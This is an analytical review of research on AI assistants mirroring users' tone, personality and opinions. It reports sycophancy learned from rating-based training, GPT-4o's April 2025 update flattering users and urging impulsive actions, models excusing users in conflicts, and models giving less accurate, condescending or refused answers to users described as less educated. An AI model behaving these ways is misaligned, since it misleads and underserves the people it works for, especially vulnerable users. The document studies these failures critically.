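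Participants liked the medium persona best. They rated it higher than the low persona on all six measures: intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, trust, likeability and intention to use such a chatbot. They rated it significantly higher than the high persona only on intelligence and likeability. Desai attributes the high persona's lower ratings to people disliking a "try-hard."

The low persona is a weak comparison, though. Setting every trait low makes a chatbot disagreeable, careless and anxious as well as reserved, so its poor ratings don't show that people dislike a plain, quiet assistant. The more useful result is that setting every trait high didn't help. But because all five traits changed together, we can't tell whether the problem with the high persona was too much enthusiasm or something else.

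The researchers also concluded that people preferred chatbots with personalities like their own. They treated the five traits of the participant, *P*, and of the chatbot, *C*, as points in space and measured how far apart they were:

alignment = 1 − √(Σ(P − C)²) / √80

Each trait is scored from 1 to 5, so the greatest possible distance is √80 and alignment ranges from 0 to 1. Alignment correlated with the six ratings at between 0.23 and 0.30.

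But the medium persona is in the middle of every scale, so it is fairly close to almost everybody. For someone with the sample's average personality, alignment would be 0.80 with the medium persona, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. Average enjoyment and trust were also highest for the medium persona and lowest for the low one. People who used the medium persona tended to have high alignment and give high ratings, so alignment and ratings would have been correlated even if nobody cared about similarity.

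To check for this, the researchers tested whether alignment still predicted the ratings once they accounted for which persona each person had used. Most of the relationship disappeared. Alignment explained a further 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was borderline significant, and less than 2% for each of the other ratings, which was not significant. With 150 people, the experiment could have missed a small benefit of matching. Its results support a moderate default much more strongly than they support fitting a personality to each user.

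The trip-planning task also provides a rough measure of usefulness, which the friendly chats and debates lacked. Participants had to finish seven steps, ending with a timed itinerary. Of the 50 people in each group, 44 finished with the low persona, 41 with the medium and 45 with the high. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the persona that people liked best didn't help more of them finish. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the itineraries, and no participants took the trip they planned.

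## When the assistant agrees with the user

Tone and opinion are hard to separate, so an assistant that copies a user's tone may also endorse their opinion. Suppose the tenant writes, "he is STEALING my deposit!!" A reply in the same tone might be, "That's outrageous, don't let him get away with it!" This implies that the landlord is in the wrong, but the assistant hasn't seen the lease.

The assistant could have written, "That sounds infuriating. But if you leave two months early, he may be allowed to keep some of it." This acknowledges the anger without endorsing the accusation. Assistants often fail to separate the two, partly because of how developers train them.

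### How ratings teach agreement

People tend to rate agreement highly. Eder and colleagues found that users trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful.

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect on a trained model. If agreeing answers score *g* points higher than disagreeing ones, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of β, the model earns the most reward by changing its odds of agreeing as follows:

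new odds = old odds × e^(g/β)

As an invented example, suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. In the formula for reward models, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2 points. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing about 88% of the time. With a weight of 0.05, it would agree about 98% of the time. A bias that raters would hardly notice in themselves could therefore come to dominate a model's behaviour, although developers also reward other qualities, such as correctness, which can counteract it.

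Training a model to sound warm may have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares models with warmer versions of themselves. The researchers asked each question with and without a wrong belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X", and measured how much the belief raised the error rate. Training for warmth can make models more sycophantic, so a developer who sets out to change only a model's tone can't assume that its judgement will stay the same.

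### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it praised almost anything. Willison, a software developer and blogger, shared an example in which ChatGPT called a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

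ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation, included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." Willison (2025) published the leaked wording in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the prompt to tell ChatGPT to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. On Monday, OpenAI started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

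OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen cases where memory of the user made the problem worse, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

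Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy yet, its other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that people liked but that served them badly. In the two-selves model, all three measures could reflect the impulsive self.

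### Was the "vibe" instruction to blame?

The leaked prompt suggested a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT had become sycophantic because OpenAI told it to match its users. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had given this some support when he wrote that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. On 30 April, Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, but said that without a denial he had decided to believe it was.

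He later added a correction to his post. OpenAI had said that the line wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt long before the problem began.

The "vibe" line was at most one cause of the sycophancy, and OpenAI's two published accounts don't mention it. They confirm that the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage while it withdrew the model. That doesn't show that the old wording caused the sycophancy, because telling a model to avoid flattery could reduce flattery whatever its cause.

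The episode is therefore weak evidence against matching a user's tone. It is better evidence that training on quick ratings is dangerous, though OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes.

### Taking the user's side in a conflict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. To measure how common such advice is, they first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models affirmed what the poster had done 51% of the time.

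Across this and two other sets of situations, the researchers report that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since a percentage increase from the forum's rate of zero would be undefined.

Current assistants may do better in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quoted in May 2026, found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking such guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures aren't comparable with the 51%, because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers were in the wrong.

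The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or took the forum's view. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic advice, on scales from 1 to 7.

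| Outcome | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received sycophantic advice rated it more highly and were more eager to return for advice, but were less willing to reconcile with the other person in the conflict. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

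The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the third experiment, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict. Some participants may have had nothing to apologize for, in which case an assistant that affirmed them was giving good advice.

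In the first experiment, both the sycophantic and the critical replies were sometimes warm and human-like and sometimes neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so making an assistant sound colder would be unlikely to protect users from bad advice. In the second experiment, people thought less of advice when they believed it came from AI, but the advice influenced them just as much.

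### More extreme and more certain

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Three groups talked about gun control. The chatbot was instructed to validate the first group's views and question the second's, and it had no special instructions for the third. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

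*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, people who talked to the validating chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. Those who talked to the questioning chatbot became 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small, but they followed a single brief conversation.

The chatbot without special instructions didn't make people significantly more extreme, so we shouldn't assume that ordinary chatbots have the same effects as one told to be sycophantic.

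Participants also preferred the validating chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but judged the questioning ones highly biased. Users who see agreement as fairness are unlikely to notice that an assistant is flattering them. In the conflict experiments, participants also often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third was meant to separate two parts of sycophancy, validating the user and supplying facts that support their view. Its chatbots agreed or disagreed with the user, either with facts or without. Chatbots that agreed left people more extreme than chatbots that disagreed when both supplied facts, but Iyer reports no difference when neither did.

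Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. If so, an assistant could reassure the tenant and still describe the landlord's case fairly. Quoting only the parts of the lease that help the tenant would do more harm, even in a neutral tone.

### When the ordinary assistant is already agreeable

Naveed and Fain compared four chatbots, all using GPT-5.4-mini. They gave one no special instructions, told one to be mildly sycophantic and another to be strongly sycophantic, and told a more candid "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful.

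The researchers first tested how well each version stuck to true answers when a simulated user kept challenging them. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

They then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the objective version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Adding sycophancy to the ordinary version didn't improve its ratings significantly, perhaps because it was already quite agreeable. On a benchmark of stated opinions, the ordinary version agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version.

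A developer who relied on these ratings would have rejected the most accurate version. But the experiments give little evidence that the objective version helped people more. People who used it were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who used the ordinary version, but they didn't change those opinions significantly more often. An AI grader rated their final emails no better. With about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could have missed modest benefits.

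Most of these experiments involved only one brief session. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI gave immediate emotional support but, over time, made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

### What memory adds

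To agree with someone who hasn't stated a view, an assistant has to infer one, and its memory of past conversations can help. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with 38 American students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks.

The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts based on posts from the same Reddit forum, which had blamed the person asking in every case. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile summarizing those conversations. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

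| Model | Sycophantic without history | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini excused the user in about three in ten cases without a memory profile and roughly three in four with one. The profile made no significant difference to GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, which shows that memory doesn't have to make an assistant more agreeable.

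The models may not have been using the information they had about the students. Unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, with nothing about the user in them, raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. How accurately Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini modeled a student's personality made no significant difference to sycophancy. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have had more effect than the memories.

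For political views, though, the effect of past conversations depended on how accurately the model could infer those views. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, with and without a student's past conversations. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each answer reflected their own politics. Past conversations made no significant difference on average, but going from no understanding of a student's politics to a very accurate one raised the rating by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

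In this case, the assistant's memory did contain a view it could reflect. Users can easily miss this effect, because an answer can lean towards their politics without agreeing with anything they have said. A tenant who has often complained about landlords might get an explanation of rent control that focuses on its benefits, and couldn't tell that another user got a different one.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalization made the models more emotionally aligned with the user, but its effect on their independent judgement depended on the role they were playing. Developers therefore need to test emotional alignment and independent judgement separately.

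### Tailoring an argument to someone

An assistant can also use what it knows about a user to argue against them. In an experiment Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025, 900 people debated a topic online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents about 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without the facts, it wasn't significantly more persuasive than humans.

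That pattern doesn't show how much the facts helped, because a significant effect and a non-significant one can be nearly the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the benefit of personalization in much larger experiments on British political issues, with almost 77,000 participants. Personalization shifted opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average. The way developers trained and prompted the models made a much bigger difference.

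Some of the more favourable evidence concerns how persuasive a message seems. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology (a standardized effect of 0.18). They were also willing to give more to politicians who used such messages. People one standard deviation more liberal would give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician with a liberal message rather than a conservative one. But the debates run by Eder and colleagues showed that seeming persuasive is different from changing someone's mind.

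Even if tailoring worked very well, that wouldn't be evidence for mirroring, because an assistant can fit an argument to a person without copying their writing or agreeing with them. Suppose the assistant wants to convince the tenant not to leave early. If the tenant worries about debt, it could point out that two months' rent might exceed the deposit. If they care about keeping promises, it could say that the landlord has relied on the lease too. A reply like "ugh landlords, been there" sounds like the tenant but gives them no argument.

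The political messages blur this distinction because a message based on someone's values can also suggest that the sender shares them. The distinction is clearer in the debates, where GPT-4 had personal facts about its opponent but argued the opposite side, so any advantage it gained from those facts didn't come from agreeing.

### Disagreeing in a familiar tone

The tenant needs to know about the two months' rent, and might take the news better from an assistant that sounds like a friend than from one that sounds like the landlord's lawyer. On this view, a shared tone could help an assistant correct its users by making disagreement easier to accept.

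People resist disagreement from a source they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who were led to see a chatbot as politically biased found it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Rathje and colleagues found that people see disagreeing chatbots as biased, so a tone that made an assistant seem less like an opponent might help.

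Some evidence also suggests that a chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with the user. Sun and Wang (2025) varied a chatbot's friendliness and sycophancy separately in an experiment with 224 people. Sycophancy made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered people's trust in it. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of the study, sycophancy increased trust only when the chatbot was less friendly.

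The first conflict experiment by Cheng and colleagues had a similar result. Sycophancy raised people's trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.61 points, but a warm tone reduced that gain by 0.57. If the first figure refers to the neutral tone, as it would in a standard analysis, sycophancy added almost nothing to trust when the reply was already warm. This interaction was only just significant, so it needs replication. Still, both results suggest that an assistant can earn trust through warmth without having to agree.

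*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, a study of political conversations between people, offers more indirect support. An AI assistant suggested changes to messages that people were about to send to someone they disagreed with. They could accept a suggestion, edit their message or send the original. The suggestions improved the conversations and made people more willing to let others express opposing views.

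None of these experiments tested whether an assistant should copy its user's tone. They involved friendliness, warmth and help with wording, which a developer could offer everyone in the same style. Copying a curt user would remove the friendliness that seemed to help. Also, a tone that lowers people's resistance would work just as well when the assistant is mistaken.

A direct test would start with people who hold a false belief about something they care about, such as their rights as tenants. The assistant would give everyone the same correction, written either in the user's style or in a friendly standard one. The researchers would then check whether people had the facts right a week later and how much they had liked the assistant.

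## Effects on work, accuracy and mental health

Most research on mirroring measures what people like. Fewer studies measure how it affects them afterwards, and few of those compare an assistant that resembles its user with one that doesn't. In one experiment that comes close, outsiders judged work that people had produced with an assistant's help.

### Making adverts with an assigned partner

In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 1,258 Americans with versions of GPT-4o. Participants answered ten questions about their Big Five personality traits. The researchers then randomly set each of the assistant's five traits to high or low, which gave 32 possible personalities. Each pair had 40 minutes to make display ads for a real think tank's year-end report. The assistant could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only the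 person could submit an ad.

Nearly 1,200 other people rated the 7,266 finished ads on their text, their images and how likely they would be to click. The table lists the pairings that significantly affected these ratings.

| Person | Assistant | Effect on the ads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraverted | Extraverted | Better text |
| Conscientious | Conscientious or open | Better text and images |
| Open | Conscientious | Better text |
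| Extraverted | Conscientious | Worse text and images, fewer likely clicks |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | Worse text |
| Open | Agreeable | Worse text |
| Agreeable | Extraverted | Worse text |
| Agreeable | Open | Worse images |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | Fewer likely clicks |

When the researchers combined the three ratings into one score, only three pairings had a clear effect, and all of them lowered quality. The worst was an extraverted person with a conscientious assistant, followed by a conscientious person with an agreeable assistant, and then a neurotic person with a conscientious assistant.

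Some pairings of user and assistant personalities produced more ads but lower quality. Agreeable people submitted more ads with an open assistant, but raters thought the images were worse. Extraverts submitted more with an agreeable assistant.

The researchers also ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. According to MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), better text raised the click-through rate by about 7% and cut the cost per click by about 30 cents. Ads made by neurotic people paired with neurotic assistants got more clicks than the ads' quality ratings could explain.

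Participants also rated how well they had worked with their partner. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no single pairing that significantly changed those ratings. A company that asked users whether they worked well with their assistant might therefore have missed the pairings that made the ads worse.

### Did similar partners do better?

If similarity helped, extraverts would gain more than introverts from an extraverted assistant, and if contrast helped, they would gain less. The same applies to the other traits. Two of the five same-trait pairings raised the quality ratings and none significantly lowered them, so this part of the evidence favours similarity. But most of the significant results involve two different traits, such as an extraverted person and a conscientious assistant, and neither theory predicts the effect of those pairings.

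Even the favourable results don't show that matching was the best choice. Leaving aside a person's other traits, the effect of making the assistant conscientious is:

change in quality = A + B × T

*T* is the person's conscientiousness, from 0 to 1. *A* is the effect on someone who scores 0, and *B* is the pairing effect. Suppose *A* is −0.5 and *B* is +0.4. The pairing effect is positive, as expected if similarity helps, but a conscientious assistant still makes everyone's ads worse, by 0.5 points for the least conscientious person and 0.1 for the most conscientious.

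Ju and Aral found that conscientious assistants lowered text quality on average, while extraverted ones raised it. Conscientious people may have benefited from a conscientious assistant, or it may only have harmed their work less. Giving everyone a more extraverted, less conscientious assistant might have worked as well as matching assistants to users, but the experiment didn't compare a matching rule with the best single personality.

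Ju and Aral suggest that quality fell when assertive or goal-driven people worked with compliant assistants that didn't challenge them. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in their chat logs. With neurotic people, conscientious assistants pushed back in 0.4% of messages and less conscientious ones in 0.5%, a difference of one message in a thousand.

The researchers also co-founded a company that sells AI personalization. They note that the results may not carry over to tasks such as coding. The experiment used a 2024 model for a single session. The researchers assigned the assistants' personalities in advance, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an assistant copied its user's writing.

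### Worse answers for users who seem less educated

Accuracy is easier to judge than an advert because many questions have a known answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science or common misconceptions. Before each question, they added a short biography that indicated the user's education, English proficiency or country. They also asked the questions without a biography.

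On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. On the science questions, the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users wasn't significant.

Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of the questions when the user was a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. It sometimes refused questions that it answered correctly for other users. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users. One began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" This is an especially bad form of mirroring, because Claude was given only a description of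 the user and made up the way of speaking it imitated.

The wording of the questions never changed, so the experiment shows how the models reacted to a description of the user, not to careless writing. The researchers acknowledge that some of the biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. But an assistant with memory can store similar facts about a real user.

### Typos and medical advice

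In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 patient messages from a cancer dataset and a Reddit health forum and altered the writing of each in nine ways, such as adding typos or putting everything in lower case. The changes were meant to leave the medical facts the same. Four models, including GPT-4 and one specialized for medicine, then responded with advice. The researchers recorded whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician or having something like a lab test.

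Models can give different answers even to identical messages, so the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation:

effect of wording = changes after rewording − changes after asking again

The table shows the results for advice to manage at home, in percentage points and averaged over the four models. The last column covers only the messages that a clinician had also judged.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
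| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Colourful language, such as slang and dramatic expressions, harmed the advice most. Typos mainly made the advice less stable and did not clearly shift it towards less care. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but the paper's figures of that size count changes in both directions. The increase was closer to 5 percentage points.

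A small language model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, so it may have altered the meaning slightly. A change in meaning can't explain the results for lower case and extra spaces, which the researchers added with simple text-editing rules. The same model also classified the answers, which may have introduced errors.

Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so a standard test could miss the problem. Wrongly keeping a patient at home could be much more dangerous than wrongly sending one to the doctor, but both errors lower accuracy equally.

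In another test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Typos lowered accuracy by about 7 points, whether the model read the whole case at once or questioned a simulated patient.

These changes seem to affect doctors less than models. MIT News reports that in follow-up work by the same team, the changes didn't affect clinicians' accuracy. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that language style changed models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

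Writing confidently is also risky. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt contained someone else's opinion in assertive language, and it recommends that users hedge. But in Gourabathina's study, uncertain language also changed the AI's advice.

### Whether newer models still do it

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on writing tasks such as drafting personal messages, summarizing and editing. The requests came from real ones that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese. A model translated each request into English several times, with instructions to write at different skill levels. These ranged from 1 to 4 for each of five qualities: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (which includes spelling and punctuation).

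The models mostly didn't copy misspellings or grammatical mistakes, but when a request had weaker organization or vocabulary, so did the response. Someone who asks for help because their English is weak may therefore get a correctly spelled letter that is still badly organized.

Less fluent requests also got worse responses overall. Each one-point improvement in one quality of a request went with a response score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Making a model ten times larger went with a gain of about 0.21 points. If the relationship is linear, raising the most influential quality from its lowest level to its highest would add about 0.42 points, twice the gain from the larger model.

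Some of this gap may be justified, because the lowest level for content called for vague or insufficient ideas, and an assistant can't write a good letter without knowing what it should say. But mechanics also had one of the larger effects, and errors such as misplaced commas rarely make a request unclear. Another language model gave the scores, and its ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.55 with people's.

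So the problem hasn't gone away in open-weight models, at least for writing tasks. We can't tell from these results whether the latest commercial assistants still change their medical advice because of a typo.

### Why the substance should stay the same

A carelessly written message can be a reason for an assistant to present its answer differently. Someone who writes in simple English may want simple English back. But a misspelling doesn't change the terms of a lease or whether chest pain needs a doctor. Two messages that contain the same facts should get the same recommendation, even if the assistant words it differently.

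Careless messages often leave facts out, but the assistant can ask for them, as it could ask the tenant for the lease. Even if the assistant copies the tenant's style and has room for only two short sentences, one of them has to mention the two months' rent.

The way someone writes is sometimes relevant, since a person who normally writes clearly and suddenly sends jumbled sentences may be ill. That would be a reason to recommend more care, but the models in Gourabathina's study often recommended less.

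Fairness makes the case stronger. Gourabathina and colleagues chose typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience of technology. These patients may have fewer other sources of advice. Poole-Dayan and colleagues worry that the people who receive the worst answers are also the least able to notice.

Researchers don't know exactly why models do this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may play a part, because raters who know little about a subject tend to reward answers that confirm what they already believe. Mirroring could also contribute, since a model that has learned to continue a text in the same style may also have learned to match its quality.

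### Matching lessons to learning styles

Education has a longer history of matching people to the format they prefer. Many teachers believe that "visual learners" learn best from pictures and "auditory learners" from listening. *Why educators endorse a neuromyth* suggests that this belief may have arisen because people do express such preferences, and others assume that the preferred format is also the most effective. A designer who gives users the style they like makes the same inference from preference to need.

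*Dispelling the Myth* reports that a 2008 review by Pashler and colleagues found too little evidence to justify using learning styles in teaching. The meshing hypothesis is their name for the idea that people learn better in their favoured format. An experiment supports it only if visual learners do better with pictures and verbal learners do better with text.

These invented test scores show why a benefit from matching isn't enough:

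| | Picture lesson | Text lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual learners | 80 | 60 |
| Verbal learners | 72 | 70 |

Both groups of students do better with pictures. With equal numbers in each group, giving everyone the picture lesson would produce an average of 76, compared with 75 when all students get their preferred format. Matching seems to help by 9 points if those students are compared only with students who get the other format, who average 66.

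In *Is it really a neuromyth?*, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024) combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matching instruction to learning style improved learning by 0.31 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57). But only 26% of the learning measures showed benefits for at least two styles, as a crossover requires. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger also considered many of the studies low quality. An earlier meta-analysis, *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, found no overall improvement from matching.

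Individual studies can look more convincing than they are. *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education* describes a trial in which students who used material adapted to their learning style did significantly better than a control group that used the original, all-text material. The revised material may have helped students whatever their style, and the effect was tiny (0.06 standard deviations).

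Learning styles are an imperfect parallel for AI assistants. They mostly concern the choice between pictures, sound and text, whereas an assistant usually varies its tone, length or vocabulary. Unlike a pupil in a lesson, a tenant asking an assistant about a lease can stop reading, so a format they like may help simply because they finish the answer. The tenant also needs to make one good decision and may never need to remember the law. But matching still has to work better than giving everyone the best single format.

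### When a distressed user gets distress back

Suppose the tenant writes at three in the morning, "he planned this from the start, im going to lose everything". An assistant that mirrors the tenant's tone and opinion might reply, "This is a nightmare, he's clearly been setting you up." That reply looks like a second opinion, and the tenant's next message may be more frightened and more certain.

*Technological folie à deux* (2025), by Dohnány and colleagues, describes this kind of feedback loop. *Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. In the chatbot version, a vulnerable user states a false belief, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more convinced. The user then returns with a more elaborate belief, which the chatbot also validates. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) adds that many cases seem to begin with ordinary use and worsen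 gradually.

A simple equation shows how the loop could work for distress:

next distress = d + b(r − d)

Here *d* is how distressed the user is, *r* is how much distress the reply expresses, and *b* is how far the user moves towards the tone of the reply. The values in the table are invented, and the user's distress starts at 1.

| Reply | r | b | Distress after ten exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
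| Exaggerates the user's distress | 1.2d | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Copies it exactly | d | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Calmer, and the user feels understood | 0.6d | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Calmer, but the user feels dismissed | 0.6d | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In this model, copying the user's distress exactly keeps it at the same level, which is still harmful if it would otherwise have faded. Distress grows only when the assistant exaggerates it. That is a realistic risk, since language models have exaggerated other traits they imitated, such as dialect features. The equation leaves out beliefs, though, and an assistant can stay calm while agreeing that the landlord is part of a conspiracy.

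### Case reports and measured effects

News reports and court cases describe people whose delusions began or worsened during intense use of chatbots. This is often called "AI psychosis". Such cases are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how often chatbots cause harm. *The Psychogenic Machine* notes that many of the people already had mental health conditions. Some may have used a chatbot heavily because they were becoming ill, and nobody knows how they would have fared without it.

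*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) goes further and questions the name. It argues that, without systematic research, we don't know what diagnosis most of these people would receive. It also objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, because that traditionally requires a person with a genuine psychosis to pass on a delusion, and a chatbot has no psychosis.

Other evidence comes from simulations. Dohnány and colleagues simulated the feedback loop, and *The Psychogenic Machine* used simulated conversations to test whether models reinforce delusions or enable harm. These tests can reveal a dangerous reply before a real user sees it, but they measure what models write and can't show whether it makes real users ill.

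*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how people and chatbots influence each other's false beliefs. It notes that a reply seeming to encourage a delusion doesn't by itself prove that the person became more delusional than they would have after a different reply.

Experiments on people have measured milder effects. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced users' mood, which supports one link in the loop. Castiello and colleagues found that more anxious people felt closer to an anxious chatbot, which is also consistent with the loop. Neither result shows that a chatbot can cause psychosis.

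### Meeting someone's tone first

*The Dynamics of Delusion* cites evidence that contradicting delusions, the obvious alternative, is often ineffective. Someone who believes that their landlord is plotting against them may decide that an assistant that disagrees is part of the plot.

Clinicians have an argument for starting close to the person. Therapists and crisis workers commonly acknowledge what someone is feeling before they question what the person believes, because they expect people to listen more readily to someone who has understood them. In the equation above, acknowledgement keeps *b* high, so a calmer reply has more effect. The two calm replies in the table express equal distress, but the user's distress falls much further when the user feels understood.

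To meet someone's tone in this sense, the assistant should recognise how serious the situation feels without sounding equally frightened. It could tell the tenant, "That sounds really frightening, especially in the middle of the night. I can't tell what he intended, but we can look at what the lease lets him keep. Is anyone with you at the moment?" This reply directs the tenant towards something they can check and someone they can talk to.

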